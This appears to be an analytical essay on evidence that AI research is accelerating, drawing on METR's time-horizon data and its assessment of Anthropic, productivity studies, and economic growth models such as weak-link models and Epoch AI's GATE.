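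METR's time horizon seems to show something different. In Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee lists the estimates for the best-known models, and the last column here follows from them:

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
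| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

The last step is much less certain than it looks, because METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The lower bound implies that the horizon's doubling time since GPT-5 was about eight months, slower than the trend before o1, while the upper bound implies six weeks. The estimate is imprecise because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the test, leaving few failures from which to estimate its limit. As Lee says, the apparent acceleration could be a statistical artefact.

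METR has since called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The time horizon therefore became less informative just as it became more important to know whether progress was accelerating further. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive to build, and timing each one means paying skilled people to work on it for days.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The main evidence of a second acceleration comes from one company, Anthropic. METR staff examined its internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI, and whether anything would soon hinder further improvement.

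Anthropic gave METR far more information than outsiders normally see. According to the extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), this included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, and spending on AI agents over time. METR also interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

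The central measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

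METR's overall judgement also draws on the rest of the evidence. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The team disagreed internally. It had started out expecting no large acceleration, because diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power seemed likely to prevent one. That the evidence changed the team's mind is itself some evidence of acceleration, though outsiders cannot retrace the team's reasoning.

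METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Earlier in 2026, Benjamin Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI's help to researchers was probably too small to explain the leap made by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from that spring. He considered luck, catching up with competitors and more training compute as other explanations.

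If training compute kept growing at its old rate, the whole increase came from algorithms and data, so their progress must have sped up by more than the twofold acceleration overall. Suppose that compute had provided half of earlier progress, as Davidson and Houlden assume. The overall pace then rose from 1 (0.5 from compute and 0.5 from algorithms and data) to 1.9 (0.5 and 1.4), so progress in algorithms and data became 2.8 times as fast. If AI was responsible for 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, algorithms and data would have advanced at a pace of 0.68 without AI, which means AI roughly doubled their pace.

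By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, this is still not enough for self-sustaining acceleration, which requires research output to rise 15% per ECI point. Doubling output over the 16 points they examined is a rise of only about 4% per point. If as much work is duplicated as in Davidson and Houlden's median case, doubling the pace requires 3.3 times the output, or 7.5% per point. The most recent points may have raised output by more than these averages. Still, a company can double its pace even if its feedback loop would fade once its outside inputs stopped growing.

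METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. If that is right, it weakens the argument that a shortage of experiments will soon hold back algorithmic progress. But METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more information, and it has little confidence in its conclusion. The finding also covers a company whose supply of chips is still growing, so it is weak evidence about research on a fixed stock of chips.

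### How far to trust the result

The AECI mostly contains tasks whose answers are easy to check, as do the three measures that accelerated in Epoch AI's study. A model that improves twice as fast on such tasks may not improve twice as fast at choosing a research direction. METR also warns that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow for other reasons, which would inflate the comparison. If a more normal early rate were 20% higher, the acceleration would fall from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.6. People at Anthropic may also have had some good ideas without help from AI.

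The estimate may also be too low. Some growth rates rose further shortly before the assessment ended, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects. The pace could increase again if AI takes over more research tasks.

Outsiders cannot weigh these possibilities for themselves. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. It acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

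Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the cuts were made because the material is commercially sensitive and because explaining what drives the speed-up could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up research. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis within weeks.

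The reasons for the secrecy are plausible, but the company that benefits from it also decided what to keep secret. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, complains that the public was given the conclusion without the evidence, and points to an earlier case from August. Anthropic said publicly then that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was only slightly under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers would have learned more from "about two".

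The difference mattered because Anthropic uses the speed of its own research as a warning sign. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR accepts no payment for such assessments, although AI companies give it free access to their models. In the same month, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like fast progress. These interests are a reason to want a second investigation, ideally at another company, although they don't point to a particular error in the figures.

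### Why the public index looks steady

If Anthropic's rate of progress nearly doubled in October 2025, the ECI might be expected to show another acceleration. One possible reason it doesn't is that the public index lacks the newest models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from the METR report, Models 2, 3 and 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Mowshowitz argues that the released models alone could be read as showing a single leap, at Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out.

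The unreleased models make the pattern more convincing but account for only about a fifth of the estimated acceleration. Before METR's report, the technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. Since a figure of 1 would mean no acceleration, those models add 0.2 of the extra 0.9. A delay between training and release would only postpone a bend in the public record, unless the delay kept growing.

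Catching up may explain more. The ECI record belongs to the best model from any company, so a company that starts behind can speed up for some time without raising the record. Public scores allow a rough check. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scored 130, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 two years later. If Anthropic's pace rose 1.9-fold in October 2025, that 32.5-point gain works out to 12.5 points a year before that month and about 24 a year after it. Anthropic's best model would have scored about 147 when the pace changed, below the 150 that GPT-5 had reached in August, and the company would have taken the lead some months later. Meanwhile, the record could have risen by a steady 15 points a year.

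This is only an illustration, since the AECI includes tests that the public index doesn't, but it shows that the two series needn't contradict each other. If Anthropic stays in the lead, keeps gaining 24 points a year and goes on releasing its best models, it will pull the record up with it, and growth in the ECI should visibly speed up again during 2027. If the ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, Anthropic was probably catching up, or its index measures something narrower.

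### Self-reported and measured productivity

Anthropic's staff report a much larger effect than a doubling. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, people using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treats the answers as very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and because individual output doesn't show how fast the company as a whole is progressing.

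Even if the staff were right, the company might move only about twice as fast. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate is that labour has a weight of one-third in AI research and computing power two-thirds. Twelve times the labour on the same chips would then multiply research output by the cube root of 12, or about 2.3. The polls and the benchmark trend are therefore compatible, but this does little to confirm the polls, because a fourfold gain with a higher weight for labour could produce the same result.

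In May 2026, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised a similar survey for its small sample and the wording of its questions. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic had also said that its engineers were about four times as productive with Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean Mythos helped the company as much as if every technical employee could, without any AI, do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. The essay considers a benefit that large very unlikely.

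Counts of code have a different weakness because they measure quantity and not quality. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, but for this reason Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, applies several standard economic models, and finds in every one that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends on the assumption about quality, which Anthropic doubts.

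Controlled trials give much lower figures. METR had open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without, and in early 2025 the tasks with AI took 19% longer. In a follow-up with later tools, METR (2026) found that developers from the original group were 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster:

| Group | Change in time taken with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 study | +19% | +2% to +39% |
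| Later study, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later study, new recruits | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. The most favourable end, 38% less time, would make a developer about 1.6 times as fast. But METR believes the follow-up missed some of the largest gains, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI were also the most likely to drop out. Both trials also used tools that are now old, so they don't refute a large gain at Anthropic in October 2026. Some developers report very high gains, but METR's earlier study found that developers' estimates of their own speed are unreliable.

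The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey of 349 technical workers were also self-reported, and METR's *Featured Research* says there are reasons to doubt their size. Anthropic's staff have better models than most of those workers and far more compute to run them on, so some of the gap between 2 times and 12 times may be real.

### Research without human help

A full intelligence explosion requires AI systems that can do research largely by themselves. Naam examined OpenAI's published data on how often its models complete internal research tasks with and without human help. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without intervention 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was roughly 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and July's figure was close to the average.

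An 86% success rate on short tasks does not make a model an independent researcher, because failures compound when steps depend on one another. An eight-hour day contains 32 quarter-hours. If each were a separate step with an 86% chance of success, and one failure spoiled the day, the model would get through the day less than 1% of the time. This calculation exaggerates the problem, since real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes.

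Benchmarks suggest much longer time horizons. METR estimated that Mythos Preview could do three-hour coding tasks with 80% success. Naam converts the ECI scores of two newer OpenAI models into time horizons and gets about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Four hours is 16 times the horizon in OpenAI's own research. He accepts that the tasks differ but thinks the gap is too large for that alone to explain.

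The flat trend within OpenAI's data is harder to interpret than the gap. It could mean that the models got no better at unaided research in seven months. Or the tasks may have changed, because researchers who trust a new model may hand it messier work of the same length. Even a brief intervention also counts as a failure of autonomy, although a person who spends five minutes correcting an AI on a two-hour task still saves nearly all of their time.

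Anthropic's data show the same pattern. Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the company's research and development tasks, but completes none of them autonomously. Staff interviewed in METR's investigation also said that research moves faster mainly because AI assists people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more. AI's help can therefore double the pace of progress while AI still cannot run the research loop alone. Most forecasts of an explosion begin at a later stage, with full automation.

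*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a small 2026 trial of agents on whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two papers are a tiny sample, and researchers may be strict when judging a rival answer to their own question. Still, the result fits what many of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected, which was that running experiments would be easier to automate than interpreting them and choosing the next ones.

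### How earlier forecasts have done

Some cautious forecasts have already proved wrong. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI acceleration, expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. Anthropic's published estimates of the speedup rose from at least 1.5 in September to 1.7 a few weeks later, and METR's later estimate was 1.9.

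In an earlier pilot, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, experts gave a 20% chance that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on many subjects, gave 8%. METR's central estimate for Anthropic in 2026 is already a twofold acceleration, and the upper end of its range is threefold. A threefold acceleration across AI is a stronger claim than one at a single company, but if that central estimate is right, a further 50% rise by 2029 would bring it to threefold, and 8% looks low.

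A smaller prediction has held up well. When METR introduced the time horizon in 2025, it noted that the doubling time might already have fallen from seven months to between three and five. Only six data points supported the faster rate, but METR later measured a doubling time of 131 days, or about 4.3 months, for the period since 2023.

The accuracy of *AI 2027* depends on the measure. According to Naam, the scenario predicted that the best systems would succeed on 11-hour tasks 80% of the time by July 2026. METR's figure for Mythos Preview is well short of that, at three hours. Astra would match the prediction about two months late, if the conversion from the ECI holds for tasks that long. Based on OpenAI's research tasks, the real figure is about 15 minutes, 1/44 of the predicted length. On the speed of AI research, however, Mowshowitz considers METR's doubling several months ahead of the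 scenario. The discrepancy suggests that *AI 2027* tied research speed too closely to AI's ability to work alone. Its most dramatic predictions, about superhuman coders and researchers, haven't been tested because such systems don't exist yet.

The same discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about the newest extrapolations. Todd extended Anthropic's figures on Claude's role in its research and projected that Claude would lead most of that work by mid-2027 and could come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining tasks will be automated as quickly as the earlier ones were. But companies automate the easiest work first, and the figures include no fully autonomous tasks from which to extrapolate.

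## Whether faster AI means faster technological change

Anthropic may be improving its models twice as fast as before without any change in the pace of progress in medicine, farming or construction. Economists track the technology of a whole economy with total factor productivity (TFP), the output it gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Nobody can measure TFP directly, so economists take the growth of output, subtract what extra workers and capital account for, and attribute the rest to technology, as The Roots of Progress' *Is growth linear, not exponential?* explains.

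The history of computing is a reason to doubt that fast progress in one technology speeds up the rest. Charles Jones (2026), in *AI and Our Economic Future*, notes that American growth has stayed at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. A desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner's productivity hasn't risen nearly as much.

### Two readings of the long record

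Growth theory usually assumes that TFP grows exponentially, so each year's gain is proportional to the level already reached. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, compared that assumption with a model in which technology rises by equal steps. With A for TFP and τ for the years that pass, the two models are

exponential: A(t + τ) = A(t)·e^(gτ)

additive: A(t + τ) = A(t) + b·τ

The exponential and additive models are hard to tell apart over a decade. If A starts at 100 and initially grows at a rate of 2 a year, after ten years it reaches 122 in the exponential model and 120 in the additive one. After 90 years it reaches 605 and 280. American TFP has followed the additive model's straight line for about 90 years, and *Additive Growth* reports that the additive model did better in every country with TFP data. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, Lopez-Salido and Philippon ran further tests on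 American data. The additive model did better even when they initially assumed it was unlikely, and it also fitted professional forecasts better.

Equal increases in TFP still produce larger and larger increases in income, because a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. If capital earns a third of income, output per worker eventually becomes proportional to A^1.5, where A is TFP. As A goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, output per worker goes from 1 to 2.8, 5.2 and 8. Its percentage growth rate still falls towards zero.

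Bloom and colleagues estimated that American research effort had grown about 23-fold since the 1930s. If it took that much more effort to keep the steps equal, a fixed amount would have produced shrinking steps. In the growth equation, E for the whole economy was then below 0, the value at which rising difficulty and better tools exactly offset each other.

Models of the much longer run find the opposite. The economist Michael Kremer, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), assumed that every person is equally likely to have a useful idea and that population grows until food runs short. Technology then grows in proportion to the number of people, and better technology feeds more people. With p for population and c for a constant, this gives

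(dp/dt) / p = c·p

Each doubling of the population doubles its growth rate and so halves the time to the next doubling. This is the E = 2 case, in which the model's population reaches infinity at a definite date. Kremer tested the model on population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with population for most of that time. He also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By 1500 the larger ones had denser populations and more advanced technology, as the model predicts.

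David Roodman applied a similar idea to the total output of the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His equation, which also includes random shocks, is

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y

where Y is world output and s, B and δ are numbers he estimated from data for 10,000 BC to 2019. Growth speeds up as the economy gets larger if s and B are positive. He put B at about 0.55, so that once the first term dominates, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. The median path reached infinity in 2047. Roodman didn't take the date literally, and growth in recent decades has been slower than his fit to earlier data would suggest.

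The models conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different things and cover different periods. Kremer and Roodman study population and total output, which rise when there are more people even if nobody gets richer. Philippon's longer series consists of three straight lines, for 1650 to 1830, 1830 to 1930 and 1930 to the present, each steeper than the last. Viewed over the whole period, the series looks like a curve that bends upwards. Three lines are too few to show whether the breaks between them were separate events or part of one continuing acceleration, and the additive model can't be used to predict whether AI will cause another break.

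Kremer's loop stopped working because richer people began to have fewer children. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since more than halved, so extra output no longer produces extra researchers. AI could restore that link, since a richer economy can pay for more AI workers. The history of hyperbolic growth is therefore relevant to AI only if AI workers can do most of what people do.

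### Why the slowest tasks hold back the rest

The 2017 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones shows how strict this condition is. It combines tasks with the same kind of formula that other economists use for researchers and experiments. If T_i is the amount of task i that gets done, and tasks have equal weight, output is

T = (average of T_i^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

and σ is below 1, so plenty of one task is a poor replacement for another. Charles Jones calls the slow tasks weak links.

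Suppose there are ten tasks, σ is 0.5 and every T_i starts at 1. AI then makes nine of the tasks a thousand times more productive, which makes them almost free. With ρ at −1, output becomes

1 / (0.9/1,000 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9

Even unlimited amounts of the nine tasks would raise output only tenfold, because the tenth is still done at the old rate. The limit is higher if the workers whose jobs AI took over all move to the tenth task. That task then has ten times as many workers, and output can rise 100-fold. The same calculation for other shares of automated tasks gives:

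| Share of tasks automated | Highest output if workers stay put | Highest output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Most of the possible gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which is why Jones argues that growth accelerates only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. The limits also depend heavily on σ. With σ at 0.2 instead of 0.5, automating 90% of the tasks raises output at most 1.8-fold if workers stay in their current tasks and 18-fold if they move to the remaining ones.

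The calculated gain is smaller for a single industry. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so with σ at 0.5, an unlimited supply of today's software would make the country only about 2% richer. A software explosion would therefore have little effect on output if its results stayed inside that industry.

Research has weak links too. Benjamin Jones (2025) models how much AI could speed up different fields, from cancer treatments to software design. The speed-up depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI performed 90% of the tasks in software design but only half of those in cancer research, software design could speed up tenfold and cancer research twofold, based on the table's second column. Technological change could then speed up unevenly, and least in the fields that rely on slow physical trials.

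Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti quantify the weak-link argument by fitting a model to American history. According to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they found that automation accounted for about half of past growth. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites their projection that output would be 4% higher by 2040, or about 0.3% of extra growth a year, and that a growth explosion might become detectable after 2100. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds Jones's reasoning persuasive but accepts that AI itself will keep improving very quickly.

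The 4% depends on how quickly automated tasks improve. In the fastest scenario, where they all improve as quickly as computer chips have, growth rises to 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones envisions. Both sides largely accept that weak links exist but disagree about how long they will last. Past machines always left some tasks to people, so we can't tell from history what would happen if AI and robots eventually left none.

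In that case, the limits in the table no longer apply. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek conclude from a review of the economic literature that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone. So an AI company does not meet the condition for explosive economic growth just by automating its own research.

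### How AI research could accelerate alone

An AI that is very good at improving AI might not be nearly as good at anything else. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research. Better algorithms may also improve the broad capabilities that raise economic output, but the feedback loop works the same whether or not they do.

An E above 1 is enough for algorithmic efficiency to accelerate. For broad capabilities to accelerate as well, the condition is

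E + s > 1

where s measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. If s is −0.5, each 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency makes the next gain about 0.5% less useful outside AI research. Suppose E is 1.2. By the time efficiency has risen tenfold, it is growing 1.6 times as fast as at the start, but broad capabilities are growing only half as fast as they were. A runaway in the laboratory would look like a slowdown to everyone else.

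There are good reasons to expect a negative s. Training works best on tasks whose results a computer can check, which favours AI research over management or patient care. Computers also beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems. Commercial strategy may widen the gap. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that the industry has turned from seeking general intelligence to targeting coding and AI research.

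Cunningham and colleagues estimate that s is close to zero for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. This is weak evidence about broad capabilities, because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. They think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities than in broad ones in the near term. AI could then solve old problems in mathematics and find new materials by computation while messier fields made little progress.

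Progress on narrow tasks may also lead to broader capabilities. An AI trying only to raise benchmark scores might discover how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning on the job, and either ability would be useful almost everywhere. This is the strongest reason not to treat the two kinds of capability as permanently separate.

Faster AI progress could be dangerous even if it left output unchanged. Weak links delay the benefits of AI, but Jones points out that they may make the risks arrive sooner, since damage to a single link can cause great harm. Someone could use an AI that is superhuman only at software engineering to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory.

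### GATE and the case for explosive growth

*GATE*, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, is the most detailed model of a large economic acceleration. Epoch AI describes its main message as large investments in AI followed by economic growth. In the model, investment buys chips and research, which produce effective compute. Effective compute automates tasks, and automation raises output, part of which pays for more chips and research.

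More effective compute can train larger models, which increases the share of tasks that AI can do, and run more copies, which increases the number of digital workers on each of those tasks. The share rises in proportion to the logarithm of training compute. If AI starts with 10% of tasks and full automation takes a million times more training compute, each tenfold increase automates another 15% of all tasks. The tasks combine according to the weak-link formula, with σ below 1, and the result combines with ordinary capital and fixed resources such as land.

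So GATE contains the same bottlenecks that make Jones and Tonetti cautious, but its forecast is very different because it automates the remaining tasks quickly. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a sceptical podcast on the model, reports that the default scenario had the world economy growing 23% in 2027, against a usual rate of around 3%. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) lists Epoch's forecast at +30%, OECD economists' at +0.25 to 0.6% and the European Central Bank's at +0.29%, so Epoch's is roughly 50 to 100 times the others, an unusually large gap for forecasts of the same economy.

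Epoch AI added three optional assumptions that slow growth in its model. In the first, investors ignore part of the wider benefit of research; in the second, they are unsure how far automation can go; and in the third, displaced workers never move to other tasks. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that, with all three switched on, the model still produces growth of 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and explosive growth near full automation.

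That 12% depends on automation continuing. With σ at 0.5 and workers who can't move, automating 40% of tasks raises output at most 1.67-fold, which is less than five years of growth at 12%. Growth continues in the simulation because more tasks become automatable before the economy reaches this ceiling. None of the brakes tests that assumption, since *GATE* always has some finite amount of training compute that automates everything, even if investors in the model doubt it.

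The second assumption behind the result is that a planner with perfect foresight invests whatever maximises people's long-run consumption. This planner knows in advance that full automation will pay off. The best investment for 2025 is then about $25 trillion, more than a hundred times what buyers spent on AI chips that year. The two totals cover different things, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. GATE is better read as a calculation of what would be worth doing if full automation were certain than as a forecast of what companies will do.

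*GATE* lists other omissions that make its model too optimistic. The model has no separate role for data, ignores competition between companies, and doesn't distinguish physical work from office work, although AI has progressed more slowly on physical work. It also leaves out laws that might reserve some tasks, such as a judge's, for people. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that legal and social frictions are what matter to anyone who wants to know what to expect if AI does not take off.

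However, GATE lowers its projected growth by holding all technology outside AI constant, so AI never invents a better battery or a new drug. The model's explosive growth comes entirely from adding digital workers, much as an economy grows when its population does. Including AI's effect on other research would raise growth further, and in many versions would send it to infinity. This assumption also means that GATE can't be used to predict whether technology in general will speed up, because its output could soar without any new discovery outside computing.

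### What the productivity figures show so far

Actual figures are much closer to the cautious forecasts. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed more than 5,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*, a paper featured in NBER's *The Digest* (2026). According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three. Those forecasts amount to less than half a per cent of extra productivity a year and imply slightly fewer workers.

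Executives' guesses could easily be wrong, especially about a technology that changes every few months. National statistics are inconclusive too. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2026 that AI had caused an American productivity boom in 2025, after revised figures lowered that year's job growth by about 403,000. Fewer workers for the same output means higher productivity, but the revision amounts to about a quarter of one per cent of American jobs and doesn't show that AI was responsible.

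GDP mostly counts what people pay, so it misses some of AI's benefits. Brynjolfsson and others asked people how much money they would want to give up AI chatbots, and estimated that users gain substantially more than the companies earn. This makes AI more valuable than GDP suggests, but it isn't evidence that other technologies are advancing faster.

### Slow adoption or a lasting limit

Small effects so far could mean that firms have yet to adopt AI properly, or that even full adoption would change little. Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually* contrasts two such explanations. Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions, which may only delay the gains. Some writers instead suspect that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, which would keep the gains small permanently.

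New technologies normally raise productivity only after a delay. On his blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith points out that firms usually adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself. Adoption then raises productivity quickly over a short period, as studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines found. Smooth progress in AI could therefore produce years without productivity gains, followed by sudden jumps in one industry after another.

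Suppose AI can make every firm 20% more productive. If adoption takes ten years, productivity grows an extra 1.8% a year for that decade. If it takes three years, the extra growth is 6.3% a year. The total gain is 20% either way, so faster adoption only makes the growth arrive sooner. Lasting acceleration requires AI to keep making new gains possible.

If slow adoption is the main obstacle, firms that use AI heavily should gain a lead over similar competitors and keep widening it as models improve. If weak links are the main obstacle, those firms' gains should level off, and AI should make up a falling share of their costs as it gets cheaper. Computers have followed something like the second pattern. They are widespread, yet information technology has accounted for only about 3 to 4.5% of American value added since the mid-1980s because its prices fell so fast.

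The executive survey can't separate the explanations, because a firm that barely uses AI and a firm with a strict bottleneck would both report no effect. AI companies are more informative because slow adoption hardly applies to them. If even part of the twelvefold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported is real, something other than slow adoption is limiting the company's progress to about a doubling. Most other industries depend more than Anthropic does on physical work, regulators and customers.
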